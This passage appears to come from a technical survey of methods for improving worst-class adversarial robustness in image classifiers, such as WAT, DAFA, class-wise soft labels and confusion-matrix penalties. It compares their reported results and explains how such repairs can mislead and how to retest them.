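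Their method, worst-class adversarial training (WAT), sets the weights automatically. After each pass through the training data (an epoch), it measures the loss on every class in a separate validation set. The weight of class $k$ in epoch $t$ is

$$w_k^{(t)} = \frac{\exp\left(\eta \sum_{i<t} L_k^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \exp\left(\eta \sum_{i<t} L_j^{(i)}\right)}$$

where $L_k^{(i)}$ is the validation loss on class $k$ after epoch $i$, and $L_0^{(i)}$ is the loss on all classes together. If the loss on one class stays 0.5 above the loss on another, then with $\eta = 0.1$ it has 2.7 times the other's weight after 20 epochs. The ratio keeps growing until the model improves on the weaker class.

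The setting η controls how much average robustness the developer gives up. Under AutoAttack, raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 increased worst-class robust accuracy from 30.1% to 31.1% but reduced the average from 46.0% to 44.0%. The other nine classes lost more than 2 points each on average.

### Trading robustness between similar classes

FRL, CFA and WAT mostly hold back the easy classes. On CIFAR-10 these are the vehicles, but attacks usually cause cats to be misclassified as other animals. Lee and colleagues therefore take weight from the classes that the weak class resembles. In their example, three classes form a row of bell curves, with the middle one close to one neighbour and far from the other. The boundary with the close neighbour has to move much less than the boundary with the far one to give the middle class the same gain.

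Their method, DAFA, first trains the model normally for 70 epochs. It then looks at every pair of classes and transfers weight from the easier class $e$ to the harder class $h$:

$$W_h \leftarrow W_h + \lambda\, p_h(e)\, p_e(e), \qquad W_e \leftarrow W_e - \lambda\, p_h(e)\, p_e(e)$$

Here $p_h(e)$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $e$ on attacked images of class $h$. All weights start at 1, and λ is 1 for CIFAR-10. For the rest of training, DAFA multiplies each class's clean loss and perturbation budget by that class's weight.

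Suppose a model has three classes and gives the following average probabilities.

| Images | Cat | Dog | Truck | Weight after the transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.29 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

"Cat" takes 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245 from "dog" but only 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 from "truck". If the normal training budget is 8/255, cat images are now trained against attacks of 10.3/255 and dog images against attacks of 6.4/255. "Truck" gives up less than "dog" even though it is the easiest of the three classes.

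Lee and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.3% to 28.1% with the loss weights alone, to 23.6% with the budgets alone, and to 30.5% with both.

### Labels and confusions

Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation, a method by Zhao and colleagues, changes the labels rather than the weights or budgets. A small "student" network learns from the probabilities that a larger robust "teacher" gives for each image. A temperature for each class controls how firm these probabilities are. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, a temperature of 0.5 raises "cat" to 84% and a temperature of 5 lowers it to 54%. After every epoch, the method lowers the temperature for classes on which the student's loss is above average, which makes their labels firmer, and raises it for the others.

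Using firmer labels for hard classes also helps without a teacher. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on labels that gave 20% of the probability to wrong classes, then repeated the training with 5% for hard classes and 35% for easy ones. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average over all classes hardly changed.

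Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, object to setting class weights from training results. They found that the weakest class on the training data may not be the weakest on the test data. FRL and a later reweighting method, FAAL, made the class results on the two sets agree even less. WAT reduces this problem by using validation data.

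Jin and colleagues instead penalise the robust confusion matrix, in which each column shows how the model's errors on one class divide among the wrong labels. The largest column sum is the error on the weakest class. Their penalty acts on the matrix's spectral norm, a single number for its overall size, because they prove that the worst-class error is at most

$$\nu \lVert C \rVert_2 + \text{a term that depends on the network and the training data}$$

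where $C$ is the confusion matrix on attacked training images and $\nu$ is no more than the square root of the number of classes. A matrix of error counts has no useful gradient, so they replace each count with the average loss on the images behind it.

The spectral norm is not always a close guide to the worst class. It is 0.3 for a model that misclassifies 90% of one class, spreads those errors evenly over the other nine labels and makes no other mistakes, but it is also 0.3 for a model that misclassifies 30% of every class and spreads the errors evenly. In a million random ten-class matrices, ν never exceeded 1.16, but random matrices rarely have a single very weak class. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mainly from the experiments. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) applies a similar penalty to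 certified robustness.

### Reported results

The table gives robust accuracy before and after each repair. "Before" means the closest comparable training without the class-level change, which is TRADES in most rows. For soft labels, the baseline is distillation from the same kind of teacher, with one temperature for all classes. The AutoAttack rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Methods from before 2025 are included for historical context.

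| Method | Figures from | Dataset and model | Attack | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL (2020) | Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adaptive Auto Attack | 49.8% → 44.7% | 21.3% → 25.8% |
| CFA (2023) | Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adaptive Auto Attack | 49.8% → 50.8% | 21.3% → 27.6% |
| WAT (2023) | Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adaptive Auto Attack | 49.8% → 46.3% | 21.3% → 28.6% |
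| DAFA (2024) | Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adaptive Auto Attack | 49.8% → 49.1% | 21.3% → 30.5% |
| WAT (2023) | Li and Liu | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.6% → 46.0% | 21.7% → 30.1% |
| Soft labels (2025) | Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 51.3% → 50.3% | 25.5% → 31.0% |
| Soft labels (2025) | Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 26.5% → 25.4% | 3.7% → 5.6% (mean of worst ten) |
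| Confusion penalty (2025) | Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 49.1% → 49.7% | 20.7% → 34.9% |
| Confusion penalty (2025) | Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.5% → 53.4% | 23.2% → 35.6% |
| Confusion penalty (2025) | Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million generated images | AutoAttack | 63.3% → 62.7% | 35.1% → 39.3% |

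Every method in the table raised worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, often by much more than it lowered the average. The 2025 methods lowered the average by at most about a point. The weakest class was still more than 14 points below the average in every row.

Rows from different papers can't be ranked against each other. For example, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy by 9.2 points over TRADES in Lee and colleagues' tests, but by only 3.1 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Most of the difference comes from the TRADES baselines, which were 21.3% and 25.9%, while the DAFA results were 30.5% and 29.0%.

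One possible reason is that the researchers had different ways of choosing which version of each model to report. Lee and colleagues averaged the last five epochs, while Zhao and colleagues picked the version with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness, and did the same for the baselines. The attacks and training settings also differed.

A method that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on other datasets. On STL-10, Lee and colleagues found that WAT lowered both average accuracy (from 31.4% to 27.0%) and worst-class accuracy (from 7.7% to 6.7%), while DAFA raised worst-class accuracy to 10.7%.

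### How a repair can mislead

#### Levelling down

The gap between classes can narrow because the strong classes get worse. Li and Liu tested cost-sensitive learning, an older way of giving difficult classes more weight. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, it cut the standard deviation across classes from 16.4 to 5.2 points, the most even result of the five methods they compared. The worst class improved from 24.1% to 31.3%, but the average of the other nine fell from 53.3% to 42.7%, which accounts for about 60% of the narrowing. Much of that fall was avoidable, since WAT reached 33.3% on the worst class while the other nine averaged 49.2%.

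Some loss may still be worth accepting, depending on whom the attackers target. Suppose that a share $q$ of attacks deliberately target the weakest class and the rest fall evenly on all classes. If a repair raises the worst class by $\Delta_W$ and lowers the average by $\Delta_A$, it reduces the number of successful attacks when

$$q > \frac{\Delta_A}{\Delta_A + \Delta_W}$$

In Li and Liu's own test, WAT raised the worst class by 8.4 points and lowered the average by 2.6, so it would be worthwhile only if at least 2.6 / (2.6 + 8.4), or 24%, of attacks targeted the weakest class. In one of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, FRL raised the worst class by 1.9 points and lowered the average by 9.7, which puts the threshold at 84%.

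#### A new weakest class

Strengthening one class can also make another the weakest. If "cat" rises from 20% to 33% while "dog" falls from 35% to 27%, the worst-class figure improves by only 7 points, and an attacker will switch to dogs. Papers that report only the worst-class figure before and after the repair don't show whether the weakest class changed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that taking robustness from similar classes can cause such a change, so the tester should report the result for every class by name.

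The lowest of several similar results also tends to be an underestimate, so a repair that brings the weakest class level with the others can look slightly less effective than it was.

#### A weaker attack, or none

The gains are smaller under stronger attacks. The soft labels of Zhao and colleagues raised worst-class accuracy by 8.0 points under PGD but by 5.5 under AutoAttack. For WAT, the gains were 11.4 and 8.4 points, and for the confusion penalty on WideResNet-34-10 they were 17.0 and 12.4. Testing only with PGD would have overestimated each gain by more than a third.

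Clean accuracy is an even worse guide to robustness. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the BAT method raised worst-class clean accuracy from 65.7% to 74.0%, but worst-class robust accuracy fell from 21.3% to 17.8%.

#### Gains of one or two points

In Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 test on CIFAR-10, soft labels scored 31.0% and the best earlier method scored 29.5%. The standard error for a class of 1,000 images at 30% is about 1.45 points. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.05 points, so the 1.5-point gain could easily be chance. A paired test might give a clearer answer. The 5.5-point gain over ordinary distillation is much more convincing. Jin and colleagues' 1.2-point lead over the best earlier method on PreAct ResNet-18 is also within the margin of error.

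Results also vary with the training seed. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, DAFA led WAT by 2.0 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3 points over three seeds. That lead is about two standard errors, which isn't conclusive with so few runs. DAFA's 9.2-point lead over TRADES is far too large to be explained by seed variation.

A large relative gain on a small class can come from only a few images. Li and Liu score a method by its relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus its relative loss in average accuracy. Under AutoAttack, WAT scored 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 1.97 on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 score reflects a rise from 1% to 3% in a class of 100 test images, which is two more images classified correctly. Jin and colleagues' improvement from 0% to 4% on Tiny-ImageNet, with 50 images per class, is also two images.

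#### Choosing the version to report

The weakest class's robustness varies between epochs, so the choice of saved checkpoint can produce a gain by itself. If ten checkpoints are equally good but their measured worst-class results vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. This is as large as soft labels' lead over the best earlier method.

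A developer should therefore choose the checkpoint on validation data, as Li and Liu did. Zhao and colleagues don't state which data they used to choose theirs. Jin and colleagues report "the best results" under AutoAttack for their models trained from scratch, which suggests that they chose on the test set. If the baseline's checkpoint is chosen the same way, some of the error cancels out in the comparison, but the reported accuracies are still likely to be too high.

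Validation sets have sampling error too. With 100 images per class, the standard error of a 30% rate is 4.6 points, so which checkpoint scores best is partly luck. Averaging the last few epochs, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids having to pick one.

### Other responses

The developer may not need a special training method, because more or better training data can raise robust accuracy on the weak class along with the others. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images had 33.8% robust accuracy on its weakest class before any class-level repair, while a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES had 23.2%. The two models also differed in other ways, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap.

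If confusions between certain classes are harmless, the operator can leave the model unchanged and either merge their labels or stop counting swaps between them as errors, then rerun the attack with the new definition of success.

Human review can work if staff check the answers that attacks tend to produce. In Tian and colleagues' confusion matrix, 69% of the wrong answers on attacked cats were "dog", "frog" or "deer". Staff who checked every such answer could catch at most 69% of these errors, and they would also have to check all the real dogs, frogs and deer. An attacker who knew about the review would aim for another label, such as "bird". The retest should therefore count an attack as successful only if it produces a wrong answer that nobody reviews.

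The operator can also restrict how people use the model. It might still be suitable where outsiders can't supply or alter the images, or for decisions that don't depend on the weak class.

### The retest

After a repair, the tester needs to repeat the whole test.

1. Before training, write down which class the repair is for, the smallest gain worth having and the largest acceptable loss on any other class.
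2. Set aside validation images for choosing the weights, settings and checkpoint, and keep the test images for the final comparison.
3. Train the original method again alongside the repaired one, with at least three seeds each and the same rule for choosing checkpoints. A class that came last partly because of an unlucky training run may improve without any repair.
4. Attack every segment of the new model from scratch, at several perturbation budgets. Images perturbed to fool the old model are a much weaker test of the new one. For a language model, use the same number of attempts and the same judge as before, and adapt the attack to the new version.
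5. Repeat the checks for failed attacks, including a gradient-free attack, because a change in the training labels or loss can mask the gradients for one class.
6. Compare the models image by image within each class, correct for the number of classes, and report clean and robust accuracy for all of them.
7. If the result will decide whether the model goes into use, confirm it on new images of the repaired class and of any class that now looks weak.

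If the repair falls short, the developer will probably adjust a setting and try again. Each time they use the test results to choose the next setting, the test set becomes less reliable as a final check. After several rounds, only new images can show whether the class has improved or the settings just happen to suit the old ones.
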